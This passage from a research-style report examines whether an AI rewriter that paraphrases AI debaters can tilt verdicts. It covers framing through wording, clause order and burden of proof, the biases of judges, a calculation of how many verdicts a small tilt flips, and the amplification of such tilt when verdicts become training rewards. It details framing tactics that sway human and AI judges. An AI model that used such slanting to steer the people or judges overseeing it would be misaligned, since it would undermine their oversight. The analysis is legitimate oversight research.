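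Phan and colleagues ran both tests on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 90 percent on Anthropic's even-handedness test and 39.3 percent on their own measure of sentiment. The scores differ mainly because the tests measure different kinds of unequal treatment. A model fails the even-handedness test if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. The two school rewrites would probably pass, because they are similar in length and cite the same evidence, but the caveat on only one side would lower their score on the sentiment measure.

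Anthropic separately tracks how often caveats and counterarguments appear. Claude Opus 4.1 included them in 46 percent of its answers, but that figure can't show whether they were evenly divided between the sides. The company acknowledges that the choice of criteria affects the result, and that models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same place in both answers.

Graders also disagree about how much clarity should count. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders. When both answers in a pair were helpful but one was notably clearer and more persuasive, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair and Claude failed it. The two graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs overall, more than the 85 percent Anthropic found among people. Graders can therefore agree on most pairs and still disagree about unequal clarity, the feature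 that matters most here.

The prompts also differ. Anthropic asks a model to help two opponents on one topic, while Phan and colleagues ask it to praise or criticize two different subjects, so the answers to their prompts have more legitimate reasons to differ. Anthropic also tested Claude with the standing instructions from its website, which call for balance. When Phan and colleagues added these instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, its sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4. The instructions account for part of the gap, but they made the model less useful as well as more balanced.

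A score of 95 percent is good evidence that a model seldom gives one side a much poorer answer, but weak evidence that it would rewrite a debate fairly. Adding a single explanation to one side's text can change a close verdict without making the other side's text look much poorer.

### Can training make the treatment more equal?

The training that improved Qwen3-14B used about 1,000 prompts on political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half were questions about how good or bad a position was, and Qwen received a higher reward for answering them directly. The other half were requests that began "Tell me about" and named a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Gemini then rated each of Qwen's answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right), using the two slanted answers as guides.

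The reward for these answers was a product:

*reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness*

An answer earned 4 points for balance if it was at the midpoint, 2 if it was one step away, and 1 if it was at either end. It earned 3 points for helpfulness if it was substantial, 1 if it was vague, and 0 if it was useless. The two scores were multiplied, so a substantial answer earned 12 at the midpoint but only 3 at either end. A balanced but vague answer earned 4, so the model could not do well by avoiding the question.

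The training raised sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Gemini was the judge during training, but GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the gains don't merely reflect Gemini's preferences. The trained model also had the highest average of the two scores under each of four judges.

The model's stated policy preferences also changed, from −8.1 to −5.0 on the political axis. We can't tell from these results whether it treated the sides more equally because its opinions had become more moderate, or whether training can make a model treat the sides more equally without changing its opinions. The latter would be more useful for a rewriter, since nobody can train away a model's opinions on every question that might come up in a debate.

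The method would also need a different target to work on a rewriter. It rewards answers that fall midway between two slanted ones, but a paraphrase of a one-sided argument should stay on its own side. The midpoint also depends on the slanted answers. When GPT-5.5 wrote them as a trial, 55.4 percent of its pairs were too similar to serve as guides, and the right-wing answer occasionally leaned left. Training for a rewriter could instead use the debaters' own arguments as the reference, rewarding the rewriter for keeping each position intact and penalizing it for adding more explanation to one side of a mirrored pair than to the other.

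## Whose framing does a "neutral" style carry?

A rewriter could keep every claim in a debate, explain both sides equally well, and still favor one side through its choice of words. A house style needs a single name for each thing the debaters argue about, and they may disagree about that name as strongly as about the facts. Experiments show that readers can accept a slanted text as neutral, and that contested terms push a model's answers toward the side that uses them. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in rewritten debates.

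### Why can't a house style avoid taking sides?

Suppose a city council has limited rent increases, and two debaters argue over whether it should keep the limits. The debater for repeal says: "The council's rent grab has driven 400 homes off the market since January." A rewriter could take out the insult in either of these ways:

- "The council's price controls have removed 400 homes from the rental market since January."
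- "Landlords have withdrawn 400 homes from the rental market since tenant protections began in January."

The first sentence helps the case for repeal because it presents the council as removing homes. The second helps the case for keeping the limits because it presents landlords as responsible, calls the limits "protections," and turns the debater's claim about cause into a remark about timing. Both look neutral because they give the same figure and date, and an economist or a housing official might use either term.

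The rewriter can't leave these choices open, because the sentence needs a subject and the policy needs a name. Copying the debater's own words would avoid the problem but keep the rhetoric. Other choices are harder to notice:

| Choice | Wording that helps keep the limits | Wording that helps repeal them |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "Homes have left the market, but rents have risen more slowly." | "Rents have risen more slowly, but homes have left the market." |
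| Burden of proof | "Nobody has shown that the limits caused the withdrawals." | "Nobody has shown that the homes would have left anyway." |
| Concession | "Even if the limits drove out some landlords, tenants gained more." | "The limits drove out some landlords, but tenants gained more." |

The order of the clauses matters because a reader will usually take the one after "but" as the main point. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, since the side that bears it then loses. A paraphrase of a debater who wants to keep the limits could also word the concession with or without "even if". Those words grant only for the sake of argument that the limits drove landlords out. Without them, the debater has admitted it, and the opponent can build on the admission.

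A formal style can also hide who acted. "The withdrawal of 400 homes" names neither the council nor the landlords. In their experiment on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found 14 percent more nouns in model-written essays than in people's own. They didn't count how often sentences left out the person or group responsible, but using nouns in place of verbs makes that omission easier.

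The house style may also be closer to one debater's writing than to the other's. *Voice Under Revision* reports that models changed transcripts of speech the most, then informal Reddit stories, then written recollections that were already close to the models' preferred style. Two AI debaters will usually write in similar styles, so this matters more if one quotes witnesses or ordinary people at length.

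### Does looking neutral mean being neutral?

Wikipedia has one of the most detailed written policies on neutral language. It tells editors not to state opinions as facts or facts as opinions, and to prefer nonjudgmental wording. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply this policy, using passages that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased and the editors' corrections. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4, so the results describe models available in early 2024.

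The first task was to tell biased passages from corrected ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing would score 50 percent, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 64 percent. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. GPT-4 flagged one passage for loaded language even though it was only reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A debate rewriter would often face this problem, because debaters quote and characterize each other.

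The second task was to correct 200 biased passages. GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but these made up only 37 percent of its deletions. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' 4. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In one passage where an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately," GPT-4 made many other changes. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped a little. With the simpler of the two prompts, the share of its deletions that matched the editors' rose from 37 to 47 percent, but the share of the editors' deletions that it caught fell from 77 to 67 percent.

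The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers the original passages with an editor's version and a GPT-4 version, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70 percent of the time and also found it more fluent. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that its grammatical and stylistic polish influenced the ratings.

The editors weren't necessarily right. Two good corrections can remove different words, and the researchers thought GPT-4 sometimes applied the policy better than the editors did. But if lay readers and experienced editors disagree about which version is more neutral, the fact that a rewrite looks neutral is poor evidence that it favors neither side.

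An encyclopedia is an imperfect model for a debate. In one of its better corrections, GPT-4 changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "claims to treat" them. That suits an encyclopedia, which has to reflect how widely experts accept a view. In a debate about whether the treatment works, the same change would cast doubt on one side's claim before the judge had weighed the evidence.

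Additions can bring in new framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence news summaries from 27 models. One article reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey and water buffalo meat as burgers and sausages. A person summarized this plainly, while a model described a country "hit by a growing scandal." Experts and a panel of models judged whether each summary pushed a particular interpretation. About 53 percent of human-written summaries of political stories did, and nearly all the larger models had higher rates. The models were also older and were summarizing rather than paraphrasing, and the rates don't show which side the framing helped.

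Nobody appears to have repeated the Wikipedia test with current models, but a newer experiment gives stronger evidence about whether text that looks neutral is neutral. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal news channel MSNBC. The prompt asked for less emotion and a conservative style of communication, and it forbade adding facts. One original said that the White House was making it easier for businesses to discriminate. The rewrite said that the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations," which "could permit" discrimination. The original did not mention this benign purpose. The rewrite also states the convenient point flatly and hedges the inconvenient one, which is on Phan and colleagues' list of framing techniques.

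The researchers showed the headlines to 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Conservatives rated the rewrites as less biased against conservatives, by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and as more trustworthy, by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Liberals also trusted the rewrites slightly more and saw no increase in bias against liberals. Text deliberately written in one side's style therefore gained trust on both sides. However, the originals leaned liberal, so some of the rewrites may have moved closer to the middle. Rewriting conservative headlines in a liberal style would test whether readers overlook slant in general.

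In an earlier experiment, Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini only replace emotive words with milder ones, and 176 conservatives noticed no significant difference in bias. Six models role-playing those readers all predicted a clear reduction in bias. A developer who asks a model whether people will find a rewrite neutral may therefore get a misleading answer.

Models also seem to have trouble recognizing neutral words in political texts. *MABPD* (2026) describes a bias detector with a protected list of ordinary terms, such as "interest rate" and "vaccination," because language models tend to mistake them for loaded language. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia's own corrections do well on Wikipedia, but *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that elsewhere they may confuse differences in style with differences in neutrality. People had a related difficulty in *How Robust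 Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), where annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which meanings had changed.

Asking for neutrality may not help much either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling ChatGPT and Gemini models to be neutral and unbiased did little to reduce their bias toward themselves. Preferring one side's vocabulary is a different bias, but a rewriter's prompt would probably include the same instruction.

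### Does wording change a model's answer?

Framing can tilt a debate only if it influences the judge, which is often a model. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each policy question had two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants." All ten models leaned toward the side whose terms the question used. Their answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

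Changing the terms made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9 percent of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2 percent. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9 percent. The effect of changing the terms was 1.10 points for the war in Gaza but only 0.28 for immigration, despite the familiar dispute over what to call migrants.

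Premises built into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points. For example, a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. But a premise can give the model a reason to change its answer, and the multiple-choice versions were separately written statements rather than one question worded two ways. The results for contested terms are better evidence about framing alone, though even there "illegal" conveys something that "undocumented" doesn't.

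These models were giving their own opinions, and they may have taken the terms as a hint about what the user wanted to hear. The terms may matter less to a debate judge, who weighs two arguments and knows that each comes from an advocate. Still, the models consistently shifted toward the side whose terms appeared. If a rewriter regularly prefers one side's vocabulary, any effect on the judge would be a bias toward that side rather than random error.

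Grammar can also affect a model's answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) started with 239 policy statements, including one that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. They changed the form of the statements but not the content. One version was in the passive voice, and another replaced "request" with "make a request for." Two more used clefts, which split a sentence to emphasize one part of it, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request." Four small open-weight models then rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

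For Gemma 3 4B, the typical shift ranged from 0.63 points for "make a request" phrasing to 1.23 for sentences beginning "It is." For Qwen3 14B, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The policy mattered more than the grammar. The larger model in each family was less likely to switch sides. Some of the shifts may reflect changes in meaning or awkward wording. The "It is" version of one statement could suggest that organizers may request nothing else, and the passive version contains the awkward wording that a certificate "should be able to be requested."

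Unlike the study of contested terms, this one measured how far answers moved but not which side gained. A rewriter that uses the passive equally often for both debaters would mostly add random error. It would bias the debate if it wrote that "the council removed" homes but that "rents were raised," because it would name who was responsible in only one side's argument. The models tested were also much smaller than those a developer would probably choose as judges, whose answers may shift by different amounts.

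### Do models bring their own structure?

A frame also includes the order in which an argument develops. Kim and colleagues labeled each paragraph in essays by people and models by its role, such as support, rebuttal, concession or proposal. In the essays for *New York Times* debates, people followed a rebuttal with a proposal 18.2 percent of the time, and models did so 36.1 percent of the time. Models also moved from a concession to a proposal about twice as often as people, who more often returned to supporting their case.

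The difference was much smaller in longer essays for *Boston Review* forums, where a proposal followed a rebuttal 10.5 percent of the time in people's essays and 13.8 percent of the time in the models'. In these essays the models were also more likely than people to follow one paragraph of rebuttal with another, whereas in the shorter essays they were less likely to. The models may therefore move quickly to a proposal mainly in short pieces, but the turns in an AI debate are usually short.

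This habit could favor a debater who wants action. The debater against the extra lane on the ring road only has to show that the plan would fail. If a rewriter shortens that rebuttal and ends it with "the city should consider other ways to reduce congestion," it adds a proposal the debater never made. It also implies that the city needs to do something, which the other side can use.

In *Argument Collapse*, the structure of the models' writing was hard to change. Even when the researchers gave the models a person's main argument, background and tone, 89.1 percent of the models' paragraphs consisted mainly of claims and reasons, compared with 71.5 percent in people's essays, which used more explanation and storytelling. These models were not rewriting anyone's text, but a paraphrasing model with the same tendency could make evidence look more like opinion by turning an explanation or an account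 of events into a series of claims.

Models also tend to choose the same frame. In the *New York Times* debates, only 3.4 percent of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3 percent of people's. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up on sterility. Some of the people discussed advertising, religious ritual or cultural differences instead. A rewriter with the same habit as these models might present an argument about advertising as an argument for moderation.

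Giving both sides the same wording may not remove a judge's preference for familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues compared human and model claims that made equivalent main arguments. A model judge preferred the model's claim in 87 percent of debates before the human claim was paraphrased and in 78 percent after. One scoring model trained on human preferences moved the other way, preferring the model's claim in 78 percent of debates before paraphrasing and 85 percent after. In that case, the paraphrase may have made the human claims slightly worse.

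### Is one shared frame fairer than two competing ones?

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a single imperfect frame. If each debater chooses the terms, the more skillful writer gains an advantage unrelated to the evidence. Judges can also compare claims more easily when both arguments use the same name for the same policy.

The effects of competing terms can offset each other, but the effects of a shared term add up. Suppose each argument that says "price controls" moves the margin by 0.1 toward repeal, and each that says "tenant protections" moves it by 0.1 the other way. If each debater uses its own term, the effects cancel. If the rewriter puts "price controls" into both arguments, the margin moves by 0.2 toward repeal. In practice, the cancellation is rarely exact. Across terms and premises, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that wording from one side moved answers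 by 0.74 points from a baseline, while wording from the other moved them by 0.23 in the opposite direction. Competing frames can therefore be unfair too, and a well-chosen shared term may be fairer.

Philosophers have long doubted that complete neutrality is possible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and thought the second impossible because institutions inevitably influence which views flourish. An honest rewriter aims to be neutral, but its rewrites may still favor some views. Fisher, Appel and colleagues add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that a position midway between left and right is still a political position. They conclude that developers should aim for approximate neutrality, since one text can be more neutral than another even if no text is completely neutral.

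Always presenting opposing views as equals is a poor approximation of neutrality because, as Fisher and colleagues warn, it can make a less credible view look equally valid. If a rewriter uses "claims" to introduce both one side's measured result and the other side's guess, it hides the difference that should decide the debate.

A shared frame is fairer when both debaters would accept its terms and can make their whole case in them. "Limits on rent increases" probably meets this test, because it describes the policy without calling it a control or a protection. A rewrite using this phrase can also keep the debater's claim about cause and name everyone involved, as in "The council's limits on rent increases have led landlords to withdraw 400 homes since January." Even when the debate is about the name itself, such as whether a parking payment is a tax or a fee, the rewriter may be able to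 use a third word, such as "charge."

There is often no middle option for the burden of proof. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a food additive should stay on sale. One would allow it unless someone shows that it is harmful, while the other would ban it unless the manufacturer shows that it is safe. If the rewriter sums up the research as "no evidence of harm," it adopts the first debater's standard, and if it writes "no proof of safety," it adopts the second's. It is fairer to state each standard as part of that debater's argument and let the judge choose between them.

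## Can the tilt decide a close debate?

A small tilt can change the verdict when the two sides are nearly even. With plausible numbers, it would do so in about one debate in twenty. That figure comes from a calculation, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which judges decided the same debates with and without rewriting.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Two AI judges had to find the step at which a piece of multi-step work went wrong, and another model then paraphrased the reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 61.1 percent of 285 cases before the paraphrase and 62.5 percent after it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.6 to 58.9 percent. Both changes could easily be due to chance, but the confidence intervals are also consistent with real changes of several points. The task had no opposing sides for a paraphrase to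 favor, and a judge's accuracy can stay the same even if many of its individual verdicts change.

### How many verdicts would a small tilt change?

Suppose a perfect rewriter removes only the rhetoric from a large set of debates, and the judge's margins in these debates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds. The judge then favors each side equally often, and in half of the debates it is less than about 73 percent confident in the winner. Suppose also that the real rewriter adds a constant tilt of 0.2 log-odds toward the side it agrees with, as in the ring-road example. Nobody has measured the standard deviation or the tilt in rewritten debates.

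The tilt causes a flip, meaning a changed verdict, only if the rewriter's side would otherwise have lost by less than 0.2. The share of such debates is:

*share flipped = Φ(tilt / spread) − 0.5*

Here *spread* is the standard deviation of the margins, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With a tilt of 0.2 and a spread of 1.5, the fraction of debates flipped is Φ(0.133) − 0.5, or about 5.3 percent. Every flip favors the rewriter's side, which wins 55.3 percent of debates instead of 50. The other side loses more than a tenth of the debates it would have won.

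The tilt flips the outcome only in close debates, where the margin is within 0.5 of zero and so the judge gives neither side more than a 62 percent chance of being right. About 26 percent of debates are this close, and the tilt flips about 20 percent of them.

Random error of a similar size flips about as many debates, but half in each direction. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it flips about 4.2 percent. Averaging the judge's margins over ten independent rewrites would reduce that to about 1.3 percent, but the tilt would still flip 5.3 percent. Together, the tilt and the random error of a single rewrite flip about 5.7 percent of debates toward the side the rewriter favors and 0.4 percent away from it.

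The table shows the percentage of debates that the tilt alone would flip under other assumptions.

| Tilt | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.0 | Spread 1.5 | Spread 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

The number of debates the tilt flips depends only on the ratio of tilt to spread, so a tilt of 0.2 with a spread of 1.5 flips as many as a tilt of 0.4 with a spread of 3.0. The spread depends on the questions as well as the judge. People have little reason to hold debates on questions with obvious answers, and hard questions will produce smaller margins and therefore more flips.

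The tilt could change which questions the judge gets wrong while barely affecting its overall accuracy. Suppose the margins average 1.0 in favor of the truth, still with a spread of 1.5, so the judge is right 74.8 percent of the time. A tilt of 0.2 lowers accuracy to 70.3 percent on questions where the rewriter's prior is wrong and raises it to 78.8 percent where the prior is right. If the prior is right half the time, overall accuracy is 74.6 percent, almost unchanged. But more of the judge's mistakes fall on the questions that the rewriter gets wrong, which are the ones where people most need an independent check.

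### How large is the tilt likely to be?

The editing studies don't show how large the tilt is. The stance scores that Tsirtsis and colleagues used measure which side a text resembles, not how far it would move a judge. A rewrite that drops a decisive number could ruin an argument without changing its stance score. Converting stance scores to log-odds would require a judge to read both the original and the rewrite and give a probability for each.

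Even then, the rate holds only for that judge, because the judge determines the direction of the tilt as well as its size. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had 15 AI judges choose the better of two answers, then changed one answer, or the instructions, in a way that usually should not have affected the choice. Seven judges were ordinary language models, and eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it but made language models from 2026 less likely to. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 66 to 41 percent, because these models penalized the citation. Huber and Niklaus found that Llama 3.1 sometimes invented sources when it improved an argument. With judges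 like these, an invented source would hurt the debater whose argument contained it.

The best available comparison is a study by Liu and colleagues, in which 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and said which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a device meant to exploit a bias, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. On average, these devices moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 0.366 log-odds (95 percent confidence interval about 0.13 to 0.60), or 8.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the assumed tilt.

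A tilt of 0.2 would therefore have a little over half the effect of deliberate rhetoric. The comparison is rough, because the log-odds in this experiment describe how a group of people voted, not how far any one person leaned. The measured effect of rhetoric may also be larger than usual, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the rhetorical device swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. But the devices mostly left the evidence alone, while a rewriter that smooths a claim may change the evidence. Tilts of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 are all believable.

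### Do verdicts flip the way the calculation assumes?

The calculation assumes that a verdict flips when something pushes its margin across zero. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested this in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, using models that classify rows of data. They rewrote each request without changing its content, for example by reordering the columns or turning the row into sentences. They then used only the original margins to predict how often the models' answers would flip, assuming that each rewrite shifted the margin by a small random amount unrelated to the row. The predictions matched the observed rates at every level of confidence.

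Close decisions flipped far more often than confident ones. Between 32 and 40 percent of the decision models' row classifications changed under at least one rewrite of the table, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the most confident quarter did. Overall accuracy often barely moved, because the classifications that flipped were right about as often as they were wrong. The experiment supports the idea that a shift can reverse a decision by pushing its margin across zero, but it provides no evidence of a tilt because the shifts went in both directions.

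Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern when decision models compared answers. In most of their tests, 30 percent of verdicts flipped when the model had been less than 60 percent confident, compared with 3 percent when it had been more than 90 percent confident. Emotional language was an exception because it overturned even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Some of these rewrites may also have made the answer less clear, which would be a fair reason to mark it down.

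To overturn a verdict held with 90 percent confidence, a rewrite has to move the margin by 2.2 log-odds, eleven times the assumed tilt. Real tilts may therefore be uneven, near zero in most debates and very large in a few. If a tenth of debates had a tilt of 2.0 and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.2. The tilt would then flip 4.1 percent of debates instead of 5.3 percent, but these would include some that the judge would otherwise have decided with up to 88 percent confidence. Smoothing could produce this uneven pattern. In the Monty Hall example, the rewrite left out the fact that the host knows where the car is, and the whole case for switching depends on that fact.

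A single flipped verdict is hard to interpret because AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the text stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two AI judges compared the same pairs of answers ten times each, and about 3 percent of one judge's verdicts and 6 to 8 percent of the other's changed from run to run. Bigger changes to the text cause more flips. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that translating the answers or switching languages changed 10.7 to 14.4 percent of verdicts. A tilt that flips 5 percent of debates would be indistinguishable from this noise in any one debate and would show only as a lean across many.

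Many of the flipped verdicts were unreliable to begin with. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that when an AI judge's verdict reversed after the two answers swapped places, the original verdict had agreed with the reference answer only 47 to 51 percent of the time, against 60 to 69 percent for stable verdicts. Someone who cares only about the number of correct verdicts can almost ignore the flips, but they matter to someone who needs an impartial judge, because a tilt favors one side even when the verdicts are about as accurate as a coin toss.

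### How reliable are debate judges?

In the detective debates, the human judges were right only about 52 percent of the time. Speaking order affected their verdicts somewhat more than the rhetorical devices did on average. They picked the true culprit in 63 percent of debates when the side accusing that person spoke first, and in 41 percent when it spoke second. The first speaker's advantage was therefore about 0.45 log-odds, more than twice the assumed tilt. Organizers can cancel that advantage by running each debate in both orders, but this doesn't remove the tilt, which favors the same opinion whichever side speaks first.

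Of the 297 judges who read a debate containing a device, 59 percent sided with the debater who used it. Unbiased judges would have done so about half the time, since the devices appeared equally often on each side. Among the 196 judges who explained their verdicts, the figure was 62 percent (121 judges). Judges who relied on physical evidence were right more often than the rest, but they still sided with the debater using the device 69 percent of the time.

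Noticing the device may have helped participants resist it. The 88 who correctly said which side was more biased had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. A judge who reads a rewritten debate is less likely to notice a tilt, because both sides are written in the same calm style and the judge can't see the original wording.

Other work is more encouraging about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro and colleagues asked participants about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy stayed roughly the same when participants heard one expert argue for an assigned answer.

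AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. But a judge whose accuracy falls as far as Gemma's is responding to something other than the truth, and a rewriter could easily add to that influence.

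The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether a person's stated confidence identifies the close debates. Carro and colleagues found that human accuracy was 61.3 percent overall and 74.0 percent among judges who were at least 75 percent confident. In the detective debates, however, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. This may be because one of the stories misled most of its readers, with only 29 percent of verdicts on it correct. When confidence is this unreliable, a person who feels sure may still be easy to sway.

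### What if the judge shares the rewriter's prior?

Developers may well use similar models as rewriter and judge, and models from different companies hold similar opinions on many political questions. The judge will then lean toward the rewriter's side before it reads anything. If that lean averages 1.0 log-odds, with the same spread of 1.5, the other side wins only 25.2 percent of debates even with a perfect rewriter. A tilt of 0.2 reduces this to 21.2 percent.

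The tilt now flips about 4.1 percent of debates, compared with 5.3 percent under a neutral judge, because fewer debates are close. But it takes away 16 percent of the other side's wins, up from 11 percent. If the judge leaned 1.0 in the opposite direction, the tilt would flip about 4.4 percent of debates and offset a small part of the judge's own bias. A judge whose opinions differ from the rewriter's is therefore safer, though the two biases rarely cancel exactly.

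A shared prior might also change how much the tilt affects the judge. A judge that already believes wider roads speed up traffic doesn't need the rewriter to explain why, so the extra explanation moves it less than it would move a neutral judge. But that judge is also less likely to notice that the argument against the road has lost its explanation. It is not known which effect is stronger.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges keep their initial opinions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. The models were fairly neutral when answering the questions themselves, but tended to take a side when judging other answers. As judges of debates, they usually kept their initial stance no matter which models were debating. In the study by Carro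 and colleagues, debate could even strengthen an opinion. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. After reading a debate, the copies with the true belief went from 91.2 to 97.1 percent correct, and those with the false belief went from 10.9 to 3.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when given a false belief.

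By contrast, Legal Futures reported in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (2026) that skilled advocates could talk AI judges into a verdict in legal experiments. A model may have a settled view on a familiar moral question but none on an unfamiliar legal case. If so, the tilt will change more verdicts in the legal case, because the judge depends on what it reads.

Adding judges helps only if they differ. When Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of one model and gave most of the copies a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and expanding the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Lukassen and colleagues, however, found that decision models and recent language models changed their verdicts on nearly the same prompts (correlation 0.95), so a rewrite that misleads one judge may also mislead a replacement of a different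 kind.

### Can later rounds repair a bad paraphrase?

Adding rounds can increase the share of debates that the tilt flips. If each round brought fresh evidence of the same quality and its own tilt of 0.2, three rounds would add up to a tilt of 0.6. The spread of the margins would grow only by a factor of the square root of three, from 1.5 to about 2.6, because independent evidence partly cancels. The tilt would then flip 9.1 percent of debates, up from 5.3 percent. Independent random error would still flip 4.2 percent, because it would grow at the same rate as the spread.

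Rounds in real debates overlap a good deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem and a second copy of that model agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic made the judge more reliable in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, removing all the rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. If the same holds when arguments are paraphrased, later rounds would add little tilt, but they would also seldom undo the damage from the first round. However, the opening arguments in this experiment were not distorted, so it did not test whether rebuttals can correct a bad paraphrase.

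A debater can correct a biased paraphrase only if they see it. In the ring-road debate, the first debater could object that "showed little improvement" understates a two-minute increase in trip times. If the debaters see only each other's originals, neither will know that the judge has read something different. The same model also rewrites the objection, and may soften it as it did the original claim. The debater also has to use part of a short turn to object, while the opponent can use the whole turn to argue.

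Finally, the judge has to check the objection, which is easiest when the objection is specific. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a requested total. The program rejected totals that were too small, but it set the minimum too low. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

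A rewriter could reduce that objection to "the program's check may be too lenient in some cases." This would be true, but it would give the judge no specific case to work through. Smoothing therefore does the most harm to specific objections, the kind that help a weak judge most. Specific objections don't always succeed, though. In another example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the code handled zero separately.

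### What happens when verdicts become training rewards?

A wrong verdict on one question does limited damage, but a small tilt can have a much larger effect if developers use verdicts to train a model, rewarding it for answers that win. The tilt rewards the same side every time, so its effect adds up over many examples, while random errors average out and teach the model nothing.

A standard theoretical result for this kind of training shows how the effect grows:

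*odds after training = odds before × exp(difference in reward / β)*

The odds here are those of the model giving one answer rather than the other, and *β*, as in the model of typicality bias, controls how close the trained model has to stay to the original. Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced and the original model gives each answer equally often. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer is right. A tilt of 0.2 makes this 0.55 for the answer the rewriter prefers and 0.45 for the other, a difference of 0.10. With *β* at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the preferred answer are 2.7 to 1. With *β* at 0.02, they are about 150 to 1, so the model gives that answer almost every time. Without the tilt, the odds would stay even at any value of *β*.

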